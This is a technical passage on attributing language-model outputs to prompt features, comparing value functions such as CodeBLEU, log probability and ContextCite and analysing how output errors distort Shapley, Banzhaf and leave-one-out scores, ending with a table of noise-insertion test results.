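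BLEU measures how many of the program's n-grams, or sequences of n tokens, also occur in the reference. The weighted version gives more weight to the programming language's keywords. The syntax match compares syntax trees, which show how statements and expressions nest. The data-flow match compares which variables get their values from which others.

*Out of the BLEU* (2022) describes the last two parts. The syntax match is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the program, ignoring the contents of the leaves. The data-flow match is the share of the reference's data-flow links that also occur in the program, with variables renamed by order of appearance. In attribution, the base answer serves as the reference.

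Suppose the base answer is `total = price + tax`. The wrong program `total = price - tax` has the same syntax tree and data flow, so it gets full marks for both. So does `t = p + q`, which is the same calculation with different names. The two programs' scores differ only in the n-gram matches. The wrong program keeps four of the five original tokens and the renamed one keeps two, so the wrong program scores higher. It gets at least 0.5 when the four parts are weighted equally, and at least 0.8 with the weights in *Out of the BLEU*, which gives the syntax and data-flow matches 0.4 each.

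Code that does not parse can also score well. The *syntax match* file on Hugging Face uses a parser called Tree-sitter, which builds a tree even when the text contains syntax errors. The program then counts matching subtrees without checking for errors, so a missing bracket affects only the matches for the subtrees it disrupts. An analyst who wants unparseable code to receive 0 has to add that rule.

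The data-flow comparison hosted on Hugging Face returns 0 when the reference has no data flow, with a warning that suggests ignoring the score. A base answer that only prints a fixed message would be such a reference. The *calc code bleu* file on Hugging Face gives each part a default weight of 0.25, so even an exact copy of that base answer could score no more than 0.75. This does little harm to an attribution, because every coalition loses the same part and the ranking of the features stays the same. But when the base answer has data flow and a reply has none, the reply gets 0 for this part, which lowers the scores of only the coalitions that produced such replies.

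The scoring code can damage even intact programs. The data-flow file removes comments by Java's rules, whatever language the program is in. Two slashes start a comment in Java but mean integer division in Python, so this step could cut off part of a working line of Python.

Running the program on test cases would give broken code the lowest possible score and still count a correct program as correct if its variables were renamed. But the analyst would need suitable tests and a safe way to run code that a model wrote from an incomplete prompt.

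### The probability of the base answer

Unlike these measures, the log probability of the base answer requires no new reply. The analyst gives the model the perturbed prompt, feeds it the base answer one token at a time, and records how probable each token was. MExGen averages the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p\,(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x_S)$$

Here x_S is the perturbed prompt, y is the base answer and ℓ is its length in tokens. Miglani and colleagues use the sum instead of the average.

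The three replies about capitals then don't affect the value. Two prompts get the same value if they make the base answer equally probable, even if one would have produced the Madrid sentence and the other a request for clarification. Boilerplate also matters less, because the word "is" remains likely after "The capital of France" under almost any prompt and so adds little to the difference between coalitions.

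The score still depends on wording. If the analyst deletes an instruction to answer in full sentences, the model may become more likely to answer just "Paris". The probability of the full sentence then falls, even though the answer is the same. The logarithm of that probability also has no lower limit.

The base answer can also reveal information that the analyst deleted from the prompt. In "The capital of France is Paris", the last word is scored with the preceding words in place, so "Paris" is likely even if the prompt no longer mentions France. Almost all of the drop in the answer's probability comes from the earlier word "France". This matters in ContextCite, which can explain a single statement within a response and keeps the preceding part of the response in place. If an analyst selected only "Paris", the question's mention of France could appear almost irrelevant.

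*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) is a method for finding which parts of a supplied text led a model to its response. The features are usually sentences of that text. The method repeatedly deletes a random selection of them, with every subset equally likely, and computes the probability p of the original response. It then fits a linear function to the logit of that probability, log(p/(1 − p)), because the logit can take any value, as a linear function can, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The fit also favours giving most features a weight of zero. In one example, 32 perturbed texts were enough for a context of 98 sentences, only two of which mattered much.

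ContextCite never deletes the user's question, so the model never has to invent a task. Deleting about half the sentences can still leave the text disjointed, with pronouns that no longer refer to anything.

The logit makes the method sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. On the logit scale, a fall from 0.01 to 0.001 is slightly larger than a fall from 0.9 to 0.5, even though the probability drops by only 0.009 in the first case and by 0.4 in the second. Damaged contexts often make the original response very unlikely, so the linear function has to fit differences among responses that the model would almost never give.

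Even when the answer is fixed, an unnatural input can lower its score more than the loss of a fact does. In a made-up example, a response has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 under the full context. Deleting one sentence removes a name from the context, and that name's probability in the response drops to 0.01. Deleting another sentence removes no relevant fact but makes the context read oddly, so every token's probability drops to 0.8. The response's logit falls by about 4.5 in the first case and 5.9 in the second. Averaging over tokens, as MExGen does, divides both effects by 50 and leaves their order unchanged.

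Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite on summaries and answers to questions that Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini generated for up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. One test deletes the highest-scoring sentences and measures how far the log probability of the response falls. Another checks whether the scores predict the order of the probabilities under new random deletions. ContextCite did well on these tests, so its scores reflect how deletions change this probability. But because both tests use the probability of the original response, they can't distinguish a drop caused by losing a fact from one caused by general disruption.

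Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that this calculation needs more than the probabilities of the most likely tokens. After a large deletion, the next token of the base answer may drop out of that group, so its probability is missing when the effect is greatest. Some interfaces avoid this by returning probabilities for text that the user submits. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used such an interface for Granite-3.3, an eight-billion-parameter model.

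### Experiments comparing value functions

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested whether the choice of value function changes the explanation. They kept the model, inputs and attribution algorithm the same and compared the feature rankings that each value function produced. The table shows the rank correlation between each text-based measure and the log probability of the base answer. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

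| Text-based measure | Summaries by DistilBART | Answers by Flan-T5-Large |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| entailment | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| SUMM | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| BARTScore | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The text-based measures agreed much better with one another, at 0.68 to 0.95 for the summaries and 0.77 to 0.89 for the answers. This agreement doesn't show that they are accurate, because all five score the same generated replies and could share an error caused by a hallucinated reply. Their disagreement with log probability doesn't prove such an error either. The models always chose the most likely next token, so a small loss of confidence could lower the probability of the base answer without changing the reply.

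Monteiro Paes and colleagues use SUMM to represent how the widely used SHAP software library handles models that return only text, based on their reading of its code. For the summaries, they used DistilBART both as the model to explain and as the scoring model inside SUMM and BARTScore. Even so, these two measures agreed least with DistilBART's own log probabilities. The scoring model's input was the reply instead of the shortened article, so its scores measured something different from log probability.

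To test the rankings, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked features, up to about 20% of the text, and used a value function to measure how much the output changed. Rankings generally did best when the same function produced and tested them, so the test can partly reflect that function's bias. Log probability did well whichever function was used for testing, and they recommend it where it is available. BERTScore came closest to log probability among the text-only measures.

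MExGen's measured advantage over other methods also depended on whether outputs were scored with log probability or BARTScore. In one experiment, Granite-3.3 ranked the parts of an article by their importance for its own summary. With log probability, MExGen scored 18.9 in the deletion test and the model's ranking scored 9.5. With BARTScore, the figures were 15.4 and 12.4.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed 88 machine-learning practitioners news articles with the important passages highlighted. Asked which highlighting better explained the summary, 57% chose the version that used BERTScore as the value function and 35% chose the version that used log probability. Participants could judge only whether the highlights looked plausible, so the study did not measure the highlights' actual accuracy.

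These experiments provide little evidence about badly degraded outputs. The algorithms behind the correlations deleted at most three features at a time and left the questions and instructions in the prompt. For the two models in the table, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also limited replies to 1.5 times the length of the base answer, which would cut off endless repetition. TokenSHAP's random coalitions can remove most of the prompt, including the task, and the measures might differ more then.

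### Averaging over replacements

Probabilities also make it possible to avoid deletion. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, treat a token's removal as not knowing which token was there. Write r for the response, p for the prompt, and p′ for the prompt with some token l in the place of the token under study. The score of the original token is

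$$A=\log\frac{\Pr(r\mid p)}{\sum_{l}\Pr(r\mid p')\,B(l)}$$

The sum runs over every token in the model's vocabulary, including the original. The weight B(l) is the probability that l appears in that position, given the rest of the prompt. Language models predict only from left to right, so this probability isn't directly available. Shilpika and colleagues compute it with Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of l given the preceding text by the probability of the following text given the text up to and including l, then divide by the sum of these products over all tokens.

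Suppose "France" has a weight of 0.1 in "What is the capital of France?", other countries share the rest, and the base answer has almost zero probability for any of them. The sum is then about a tenth of the original probability, and the score is about the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.3. Each term in the sum refers to a complete prompt, and prompts that are unlikely under the model get little weight. The result resembles the observational value, but uses the model's probabilities in place of the data.

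The score can't exceed −log B for the original token, because the sum in the formula always includes that token. A token that the rest of the prompt makes certain must therefore score close to zero or below, however much the model relies on it. If a prompt mentions France twice, each mention makes the other predictable and both may score low, much as redundant instructions do under leave-one-out. A negative score means the response would be more probable, on average, with other tokens in that place.

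Replacements can also be unnatural. One prompt began with the word "Passage", which Llama-3.2-1B splits into two tokens, and the model responded with a confused mixture of an answer and remarks on grammar. The second token, "age", had a negative score, and the model favoured "entence" in its place. The altered prompt began with the non-word "Passentence", yet the model responded to it more coherently. GPT-Neo, asked when Albert Einstein visited Mars, responded with a series of blank spaces. Because this base answer was malformed, a high score would mark a token that made the blanks more likely.

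Shilpika and colleagues tested the method on seven prompts and eight models, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters. They compared it with five other attribution methods on six of the models and report that it was better or about as good in most cases. Seven prompts are too few for a firm ranking. The test that removed the highest-scoring tokens also replaced them with other tokens, which may favour a method built on replacement. The method needs a lot of computation, because each token of the prompt requires a calculation for every token in the vocabulary. To reduce this, Shilpika and colleagues suggest using only the most probable replacements.

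The value can vary between runs even when the response is the same. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding and shifts the log probabilities slightly. Shilpika and colleagues prevented this by forcing the computation to run the same way every time, which made it slower.

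## How an output error changes the attribution scores

An output error in one coalition can change every feature's score, even for features that were missing from the faulty prompt. Write v(S) for the value that coalition S should have received under the analyst's stated ideal, and e(S) for its output error. The observed value is then v(S) + e(S). Because the Shapley value is linear, the score splits into two parts:

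$$\phi_i(v+e)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(e)$$

The first part is the score feature i should have received, and the second is the error in that score. This error is the Shapley value that the usual formula would give if applied to the table of errors. This holds for errors of any size and origin, and for any language model.

Naudot and colleagues leave linearity out of their analysis because they never combine value functions. Linearity matters here because a table with output errors is the sum of two value functions, the error-free values and the errors. Leave-one-out and the difference of means are linear too, so their scores also separate into a part from the error-free values and a part from the errors. This separation no longer holds if the software then normalises the scores, as TokenSHAP does, because an error in one feature's score can rescale the others.

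### Which errors cancel

Suppose only one coalition has an error, and it contains s of the n features. A positive error e(S) raises the score of each feature inside the coalition and lowers the score of each feature outside it:

$$\text{inside: }+e(S)\,\frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!}\qquad\text{outside: }-e(S)\,\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}$$

Unless the prompt is empty or full, the present features' total gain equals the absent features' total loss, and each total is e(S) divided by the number of coalitions the same size as S. With ten features, each total is a tenth of the error if the prompt has one or nine features, but only 1/252 of the error if it has five. The Shapley value is therefore most sensitive to errors on nearly empty and nearly full prompts. Nearly empty prompts are also the most likely to lack the task.

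An error that shifts every coalition's score by the same amount has no effect on the attribution scores, because it cancels out of every marginal contribution. Boilerplate can cause a nearly constant error. If it adds 0.2 to the similarity score of every reply, the differences between replies stay the same.

An error that depends only on the number of features kept changes every score equally. Write g(s) for the error on prompts with s features. Symmetry makes the shares equal, and efficiency makes them add up to g(n) − g(0), so each score changes by

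$$\frac{g(n)-g(0)}{n}$$

Errors that are the same for every prompt of a given intermediate size cancel out of the Shapley values. If a value function scored every one-feature prompt 0.3 too high and made no other error, the Shapley values would still be correct. The boilerplate example leaves a small error because the base answer compared with itself already has a similarity of exactly 1 and can't receive the extra 0.2. With three features, each score is therefore 0.067 too low. The ranking doesn't change, but a feature with no influence gets a negative score.

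If an error occurs whenever a certain feature is present, all of it is added to that feature's score. But the full prompt's value is usually fixed at 1, so such an error more often also requires another feature to be missing. Suppose the value is too high by k whenever the prompt contains feature b but not feature a. In half of the orders in which features can be added, b comes before a, so adding b raises the value by an extra k and adding a later removes it. In the other half, a is already present when b is added, so the error never occurs. On average, b's score rises by k/2 and a's falls by k/2, however many other features the prompt has.

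Errors can also cancel in pairs. In the Shapley formula, a coalition and its complement (all the other features) have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so equal errors on both leave the scores unchanged. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses this symmetry by fitting only the "odd" part of the value function, which changes sign between a coalition and its complement. Degraded outputs are unlikely to produce equal errors, because when one prompt in the pair is missing most of its features, the other is nearly complete.

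### An accident and a bias

In the planet prompt, call the task a, the format instruction b and the bee sentence c. Suppose the analyst decides that any reply written without the task should count as 0, however much it resembles the base answer. With [a] equal to 1 if the prompt keeps a and 0 otherwise, the ideal values are

$$v=0.6\,[a]+0.4\,[a][b]$$

The task alone is worth 0.6, and the format instruction adds 0.4 if the task is also present. The Shapley value splits that 0.4 equally between the two, so the correct scores are 0.8 for the task, 0.2 for the format instruction and 0 for the bees.

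Suppose the model receives only the format instruction and happens to list planets, and this one-off error gives the coalition {b} a value of 0.3 instead of 0. The format instruction comes first in two of the six arrival orders, so its score rises by a third of the error, or 0.10. The scores for the task and the bee sentence each fall by 0.05, although neither was in the faulty prompt.

Suppose instead that the model lists planets whenever the prompt contains the format instruction without the task. This systematic bias adds an error of 0.3 to both {b} and {b, c}, which raises the format instruction's score by 0.15 and lowers the task's by 0.15. The table shows the scores for the task, the format instruction and the bees, in that order, under three rules. The last row uses the original planet table, in which the errors are 0.4 on {b} and 0.1 on {b, c}. The difference of means is computed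 over all eight coalitions, so it equals the Banzhaf value.

| Output errors | Shapley | Difference of means | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 1.00, 0.40, 0 |
| accident | 0.75, 0.30, −0.05 | 0.725, 0.275, −0.075 | 1.00, 0.40, 0 |
| bias | 0.65, 0.35, 0 | 0.65, 0.35, 0 | 0.70, 0.40, 0 |
| original planet table | 0.70, 0.35, −0.05 | 0.675, 0.325, −0.075 | 0.90, 0.40, 0 |

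Under this ideal, the bee sentence's score of −0.05 in the original example is entirely output error. An analyst might look for such errors by adding an irrelevant sentence to a prompt and checking that it scores zero. This check would detect the accident but not the bias, even though the bias distorts the task's score three times as much.

The bias also persists in longer prompts. If the planet prompt had seven more irrelevant sentences, the accident on {b} would raise the format instruction's score by only 0.03 and lower each of the others by about 0.003, but the bias would still move 0.15 from the task to the format instruction. Evaluating more coalitions doesn't remove the bias either, because it only makes the estimate of the biased score more precise.

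### One outlier in a least-squares fit

LIME and ContextCite fit a linear function by minimising squared differences between the fitted and observed values. Squaring makes a difference of 0.6 count nine times as much as a difference of 0.2, so the best fit moves towards a single strange value even if it then fits many ordinary values less closely. In a plain least-squares fit, the shift is proportional to the error and has no upper limit.

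The size of the shift also depends on how many other coalitions the analyst evaluates. Kernel SHAP on all coalitions of the planet prompt gives the Shapley values, so the accident changes the scores by +0.10 for the format instruction and −0.05 for each of the other two features. If the analyst evaluates only the three one-feature prompts, plus the empty and full prompts that the fit must match exactly, the same accident changes the scores by +0.20 and −0.10.

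Suppose the analyst fits a linear function to 32 equally weighted coalitions, chosen so that each feature appears in half of them and no two features tend to occur together. An error on one coalition changes every score by 2/32 of the error's size. A positive error raises the scores of the features in that coalition and lowers the rest. An error of 0.3 in a similarity therefore changes each score by 0.019. Errors can be much larger on the logit scale that ContextCite uses. If a damaged context lowers the response's probability to one in a million when it should have been 0.01, the logit is too low by 9.2 and every score changes by 0.58. A sentence that raises the response's probability from 0.5 to 0.64 has an effect of the same size.

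ContextCite and LIME may both reduce the effect of an output error on the scores. ContextCite favors zero weights, which can remove small spurious scores, and LIME gives less weight to inputs that are far from the original. Banzhaf values can also be computed by regression. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) derives a least-squares regression that recovers them exactly for any table of values, and reports that the resulting estimator was more accurate and less sensitive to noise than earlier Banzhaf estimators. That comparison covers only Banzhaf estimators, so it doesn't show that Banzhaf scores are more reliable than Shapley values.

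### Random errors

Decoding noise gives each coalition's value a random error. Suppose these errors are independent, average zero and have variance σ², and the analyst stores one reply per coalition. The variance of a score is then σ² times the sum of its squared weights. With three features, a Shapley score gives a weight of 1/3 to four of the eight coalitions and 1/6 to the other four, ignoring signs. The squares add up to 4/9 + 4/36, or 0.556. In general, the variance of a Shapley score is

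$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}^{-1}$$

| Rule | Weights with three features | Variance, three features | Variance, ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | four of 1/3, four of 1/6 | 0.556σ² | 0.046σ² |
| Banzhaf | eight of 1/4 | 0.5σ² | 0.0039σ² |
| leave-one-out | two of 1 | 2σ² | 2σ² |

If the full prompt's value is fixed at 1, it has no error, and the three-feature variances fall to 0.444σ², 0.438σ² and σ².

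Leave-one-out has the largest variance because it compares only two values without averaging. But with ten features it needs only 11 replies, while the Shapley and Banzhaf values need 1,024. An analyst who used 1,024 replies for leave-one-out could query each prompt 93 times. This would reduce the variance to about 0.022σ², below that of the Shapley value, but it would not remove a bias that occurs every time.

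A small variance is useful only if the scores don't shrink as much. If the value is 1 when all ten features are present and 0 otherwise, each Shapley value is 1/10 and each Banzhaf value is 1/512. With σ = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.02 for the Shapley values and 0.006 for the Banzhaf values, so the Banzhaf values are harder to distinguish from zero even though they vary less.

Leave-one-out also uses fewer heavily stripped prompts. With ten features, marginal contributions to coalitions of at most two other features carry 30% of the weight in a Shapley score, 9% in a Banzhaf value and none in a leave-one-out score. But deleting one feature is enough to remove the task. In the planet example, the accident did not affect leave-one-out, while the bias reduced the task's score by the full 0.3, twice as much as it reduced the Shapley value.

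The sliding window that Naudot and colleagues propose calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring features at a time while keeping the rest of the prompt. With ten features and windows of three, every prompt keeps at least seven features. However, the scores no longer satisfy efficiency or symmetry. In a counterexample with four features and windows of two, they sum to 1.25, although the full prompt has a value of 2.

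Real output errors are often related, because prompts that lack the same information tend to fail in the same way. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes applying the Shapley formula to random values, which makes the scores random too. The variance formula in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) includes a covariance term for every pair of marginal contributions. In the planet example, if only {b} and {b, c} have errors, the variance of the format instruction's score is 0.14σ² when the two errors are independent and 0.25σ² when they are always equal.

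Deliberately corrupting the coalition values would test these predictions. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) adds normally distributed noise to these values and plots the error of several estimators against the amount of noise. This noise is more like decoding noise than like the errors of a model that invents the same task whenever the real one is missing. No comparable experiment on a language model's replies appears to exist.

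### Stored and fresh replies

The variances above assume that the analyst stores and reuses each reply. If the analyst instead queries the model again each time the formula requires a value, the scores can violate efficiency. For example, the value of the task-only prompt enters the task's score with a weight of 1/3 and each of the other two scores with a weight of −1/6. These terms add up to zero when all three use the same stored value. If the task's score uses a reply valued at 0.6 and the other two scores use replies valued at 0.5, the terms add up to 0.033.

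With ten features, storing replies also reduces the number of queries from 10,240 to 1,024. It does not make any single score more accurate, because each coalition appears only once in each feature's calculation. The variance of a score is 0.556σ² with either stored or fresh replies. Comparisons between features improve slightly because some shared errors cancel. The difference between two features' scores has a variance of σ² with stored replies and 1.11σ² with fresh ones.

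Naudot and colleagues warn that storing replies can make the model seem less random than it is. Suppose the model lists planets in one out of three replies to the format instruction alone, and each such list gets a value of 0.3. The format instruction's score is 0.30 if the software stored one of these lists and 0.20 otherwise, while the average over many runs is 0.233. A user who sees one set of scores can't tell which reply was stored. Efficiency holds in both cases, so it can't be used to check the stored values.

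Naudot and colleagues also tested their methods on GPT-4.1-mini. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. Each symptom was a feature, and the prompts had four to ten features. The temperature, which controls how random the replies are, was low at 0.2. An embedding model measured how similar each reply was to the base answer. The reference scores were Shapley values computed from fresh replies.

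The scores from stored replies agreed most consistently with the reference across prompts of different lengths. Leave-one-out agreed least consistently, and the sliding window with three features fell in between. This supports using stored replies instead of fresh ones to save computation. It doesn't show that either set of scores is correct, because the reference contained decoding noise and all the methods used the same value function. The question also stayed in every prompt, so the model never had to make up a task.

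### How much error the rules tolerate

Wang and Jia prove that, among the semivalues, the Banzhaf value can withstand the most error before the ranking changes. The semivalues are the broad class of rules that satisfy all the properties of the Shapley value except possibly efficiency. Wang and Jia studied training examples instead of parts of a prompt, and the value of each subset was the accuracy of a model trained on it. That accuracy varies between runs because training is partly random.

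The theorem applies to pairs of items that are distinguishable by τ. Items i and j are distinguishable by τ if, at every coalition size, adding i to a coalition gives a value at least τ higher on average than adding j. The safety margin is the smallest total error that can reverse the order of at least one such pair, where total error is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all coalitions.

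| Rule | Safety margin | With ten items |
|---|---|---|
| leave-one-out | τ | τ |
| Shapley | τ(n − 1) divided by the square root of the sum of 1/C(n − 2, k − 1) for k from 1 to n − 1 | 5.8τ |
| Banzhaf | τ · 2^(n/2 − 1) | 16τ |

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A direct calculation makes all three margins smaller by a factor of √2, because an error can lower one value and raise another at the same time. This doesn't affect their order.

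The Banzhaf value's advantage depends on measuring error as a total. The number of coalitions doubles with each new item, so a rule that weights them equally can tolerate a larger total. If the analyst knows only the maximum size of any single error, all three rules are equally vulnerable, because errors of τ/2 in the worst pattern can reverse a pair under any of them and smaller errors can't. In the planet example, the bias changed the Shapley and Banzhaf values by exactly the same amounts.

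The condition on pairs also excludes many cases that matter for prompts. For example, the format instruction and the bee sentence each have a value of 0 on their own, so they are not distinguishable at the smallest coalition size. The theorem therefore doesn't cover their order, even though the format instruction clearly matters more to the base answer.

Wang and Jia chose a worst-case definition because the actual distribution of errors is hard to work out, even for a one-variable linear regression, and analysts may not know where the errors come from. But real errors may look nothing like the worst case. In one experiment with 20 images, five of them mislabelled, the Banzhaf value ranked the images much more consistently than the other methods did. The average rank correlation between training runs with different random seeds was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value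 and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. However, the Banzhaf value was the best at finding mislabelled examples on only 6 of 13 datasets. On a fraud dataset, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47, compared with 0.65 for the Shapley value.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove related results for feature attribution itself. They write a method's scores as a matrix of weights A multiplied by the list of coalition values. Output errors e change the scores by Ae, and the length of this change has two upper limits:

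$$\|Ae\|_2\le\|A\|_2\,\|e\|_2\qquad\qquad\|Ae\|_2\le 2\sqrt{n}\,\max_S|e(S)|$$

The limit on the left uses the total error. Its multiplier is √(n + 1) for leave-one-out, √(2/n) for the Shapley value and 2^(1 − n/2) for the Banzhaf value. With ten features, these are about 3.3, 0.45 and 0.06. The limit on the right uses the largest single error and is the same for all three rules. Lin and colleagues show that the Shapley value has the smallest multiplier of any rule that satisfies efficiency (the scores add up) and keeps each score between the feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions.

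These limits depend only on the weights, so they also apply to a language model's replies, but they can be loose. In the planet example, the bias changed the list of Shapley scores by 0.21, while the limits were 0.35 and 1.04.

The paper's main theorems require assumptions about the model. One theorem covers small changes to the input. If the model's output changes by at most L times the change in the input, the scores change by at most 2√n · L times the input change. This bound applies when the analyst replaces removed features with fixed or randomly drawn values. If the replacements must fit the remaining features, the theorem also assumes that the model's output is bounded and that the likely replacements change slowly with those features. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative and tested them on a logistic regression with artificial data. With small neural networks, they found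 that a training method that tends to reduce L also made the Shapley scores more stable.

The assumption about L suits models with numerical inputs better than models that write text, because changing a few input characters can alter much of the text they produce. A second theorem is easier to relate to degraded outputs, because it compares the scores of two models given the same input. The scores differ by at most 2√n times the largest gap between the models' outputs. If the replacements always produce realistic inputs, only gaps on realistic inputs count. The two models could be the actual language model and an imaginary one that handles incomplete prompts ideally. Failures on unnatural prompts would then affect the scores only if the removal method produced such prompts.

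### Errors that depend on how much is missing

Wang and Jia's theorem assumes that every coalition is equally prone to error. Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, show that a different rule may be best when the noise depends on which items are missing. They consider a family of rules with a parameter w, the probability that each other item is in the coalition when the rule measures an item's marginal contribution. Setting w to 0.5 gives the Banzhaf value, and setting it to 1 gives leave-one-out.

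In their model of noise, each item multiplies the variance of a coalition's value by one factor, D, if it is missing and by another, K, if it is present. A third number, C, describes how the noise with an item relates to the noise without it. The most robust parameter is then

$$w^*=\frac{D-C}{D+K-2C}$$

If D is 1.5, K is 0.5 and C is 0, the result is 0.75. More noise from missing items therefore favours larger coalitions, and leave-one-out is the extreme case.

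If deletions make a language model's replies more erratic, the same reasoning would favour rules that keep most of the prompt. This is a conjecture, since Li and Yu tested the idea on training data. Their noise model is also too simple for replies. With ten items and the values above, the variance for the empty coalition would be 59,049 times that for the full one, which is implausible for similarities between 0 and 1.

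In Li and Yu's comparison across 20 datasets, the ordinary Banzhaf value gave the most consistent rankings on only one. On the 2dplanes dataset, the best parameter was 0.80, with a rank correlation of 0.950 between runs, compared with 0.839 for the Banzhaf value and 0.256 for the Shapley value. On most datasets the best parameter was below 0.5, which favours small coalitions. Li and Yu picked each best parameter after seeing the results for 21 options, so the best-parameter results overstate the consistency an analyst could achieve by choosing a parameter in advance.

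More consistent rankings were not always more useful. On the 2dplanes dataset, the Banzhaf value ranked examples far more consistently than the Shapley value but was worse at finding mislabelled examples, with an F1 score of 0.346 against 0.412.

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, examine a systematic change instead of random noise. They scored the same training examples using two reasonable measures of classifier performance, accuracy and F1, and compared the rankings. The table gives the rank correlations for four of their eight datasets.

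| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The Banzhaf value was more stable on seven of the eight datasets. On the titanic data, the two performance measures agreed best for medium-sized coalitions, where the Banzhaf value puts most of its weight, so much of its stability came from where the measures happened to agree. For prompts, stability would likewise depend on the coalition sizes at which two value functions agree about the replies. If they disagree mainly about nearly empty prompts, the Shapley value will be more sensitive to the choice between them than the Banzhaf value.

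An analyst may also have to choose what values to give very small coalitions. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a linear regression with 100 input variables and 1,000 records, where each coalition is a subset of the records. With fewer than 100 records, the usual fitting method has no unique solution. The analyst could use a different method for small subsets or give them the same value as the empty set. Either choice leaves the model trained on all the records unchanged, but it can change how much credit each record receives. One software package ignores subsets of fewer than five records by default, which users may not notice.

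When a prompt is reduced to "Answer as a JSON array", the analyst must similarly choose between accepting whatever value the reply gets and setting it to 0 because the task is missing. The base answer is the same either way, but in the original planet example the task scores 0.70 under one choice and 0.80 under the other. Diehl and Wilson suggest measuring the range of scores across all defensible choices. They also point out that someone who wanted to favour a particular item could pick the choice that gives it the most credit.

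## How the noise is measured

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a real prompt, so researchers can't measure a method's error directly. Instead, they add text whose correct score they think they know, or check whether the scores stay the same when nothing important has changed.

### Random words in TokenSHAP's prompts

Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words at random places in prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for language models. A good method should score the inserted words lower than the original ones. With TokenSHAP, the original words scored 0.033 higher on average. The gap was 0.019 when Llama 3 assigned the scores after seeing some examples, and 0.017 when the scores were random.

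The last figure is odd because random scores carry no information about which words belong in the prompt, so the expected gap should be zero. Pooling words from prompts of different lengths could produce it. Suppose one prompt has five original and five inserted words, another has five original and one inserted, and the scores in each prompt add up to 1. Random scores then average 0.10 per word in the first prompt and 0.17 in the second. Across both prompts, the original words average 0.133 and the inserted words 0.111, a gap of 0.022 that comes entirely from the pooling. Horovicz and Goldshmidt don't explain how they pooled the words, so this is only a possible cause. They also don't report the number of prompts or a significance test, which makes it hard to judge TokenSHAP's lead of 0.016 over random scores.

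An inserted word can also change the reply, in which case a high score is correct. Shimgekar and colleagues found that a single random word significantly lowered accuracy in six of seven models. A high score for an inserted word in TokenSHAP's test could therefore be an error or an accurate measurement.

### FeatureSHAP's injection tests

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* tries to remove this ambiguity by keeping only cases where the inserted text left the output unchanged. Its method, FeatureSHAP, uses TokenSHAP's calculation with larger features. GPT-4.1-mini splits the written specification into segments when the model writes code, and a parser splits the function into its declaration and top-level statements when the model summarises code. FeatureSHAP deletes features outright and uses CodeBLEU to compare code outputs and BERTScore to compare summaries.

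The researchers used 1,140 Python programming tasks from BigCodeBench and 846 Python functions from a cleaned version of CodeSearchNet. They explained the outputs of four models: Qwen2.5-Coder with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1-nano. All four used greedy decoding, which always outputs the model's most likely next token.

In the nonsensical test, the inserted text was one of 20 grammatical but absurd sentences, such as a claim about zebras finding their way through caves by sonar. In the cross-sample test, it was a feature from another prompt in the same benchmark, such as an instruction to implement binary search added to a prompt about strings. The inserted text was about as long as the prompt's own features.

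The researchers then ran the model with and without the inserted text and kept only the cases in which the two outputs were identical. They also excluded prompts with more than 12 features. The Noise Score is the inserted feature's normalised score, so lower is better. The version of *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* published in 2026 adds TokenSHAP as a comparison, summing its scores over the tokens of the inserted text.

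The table gives mean Noise Scores, with the nonsensical test before the slash and the cross-sample test after it. GPT-5-mini was used only in the cross-sample test, where it assigned scores by reading the prompt, the output and the list of features.

| Task and explained model | Cases kept | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | GPT-5-mini | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code, Qwen 3B | 245 / 114 | 0.011 / 0.009 | 0.044 / 0.067 | 0.028 | 0.168 / 0.157 |
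| code, Qwen 7B | 395 / 210 | 0.021 / 0.018 | 0.047 / 0.096 | 0.022 | 0.161 / 0.170 |
| code, Qwen 32B | 341 / 145 | 0.010 / 0.018 | 0.054 / 0.098 | 0.025 | 0.167 / 0.146 |
| code, GPT-4.1-nano | 127 / 54 | 0.029 / 0.025 | 0.102 / 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.180 / 0.163 |
| summary, Qwen 3B | 159 / 119 | 0.049 / 0.034 | 0.070 / 0.060 | 0.025 | 0.173 / 0.163 |
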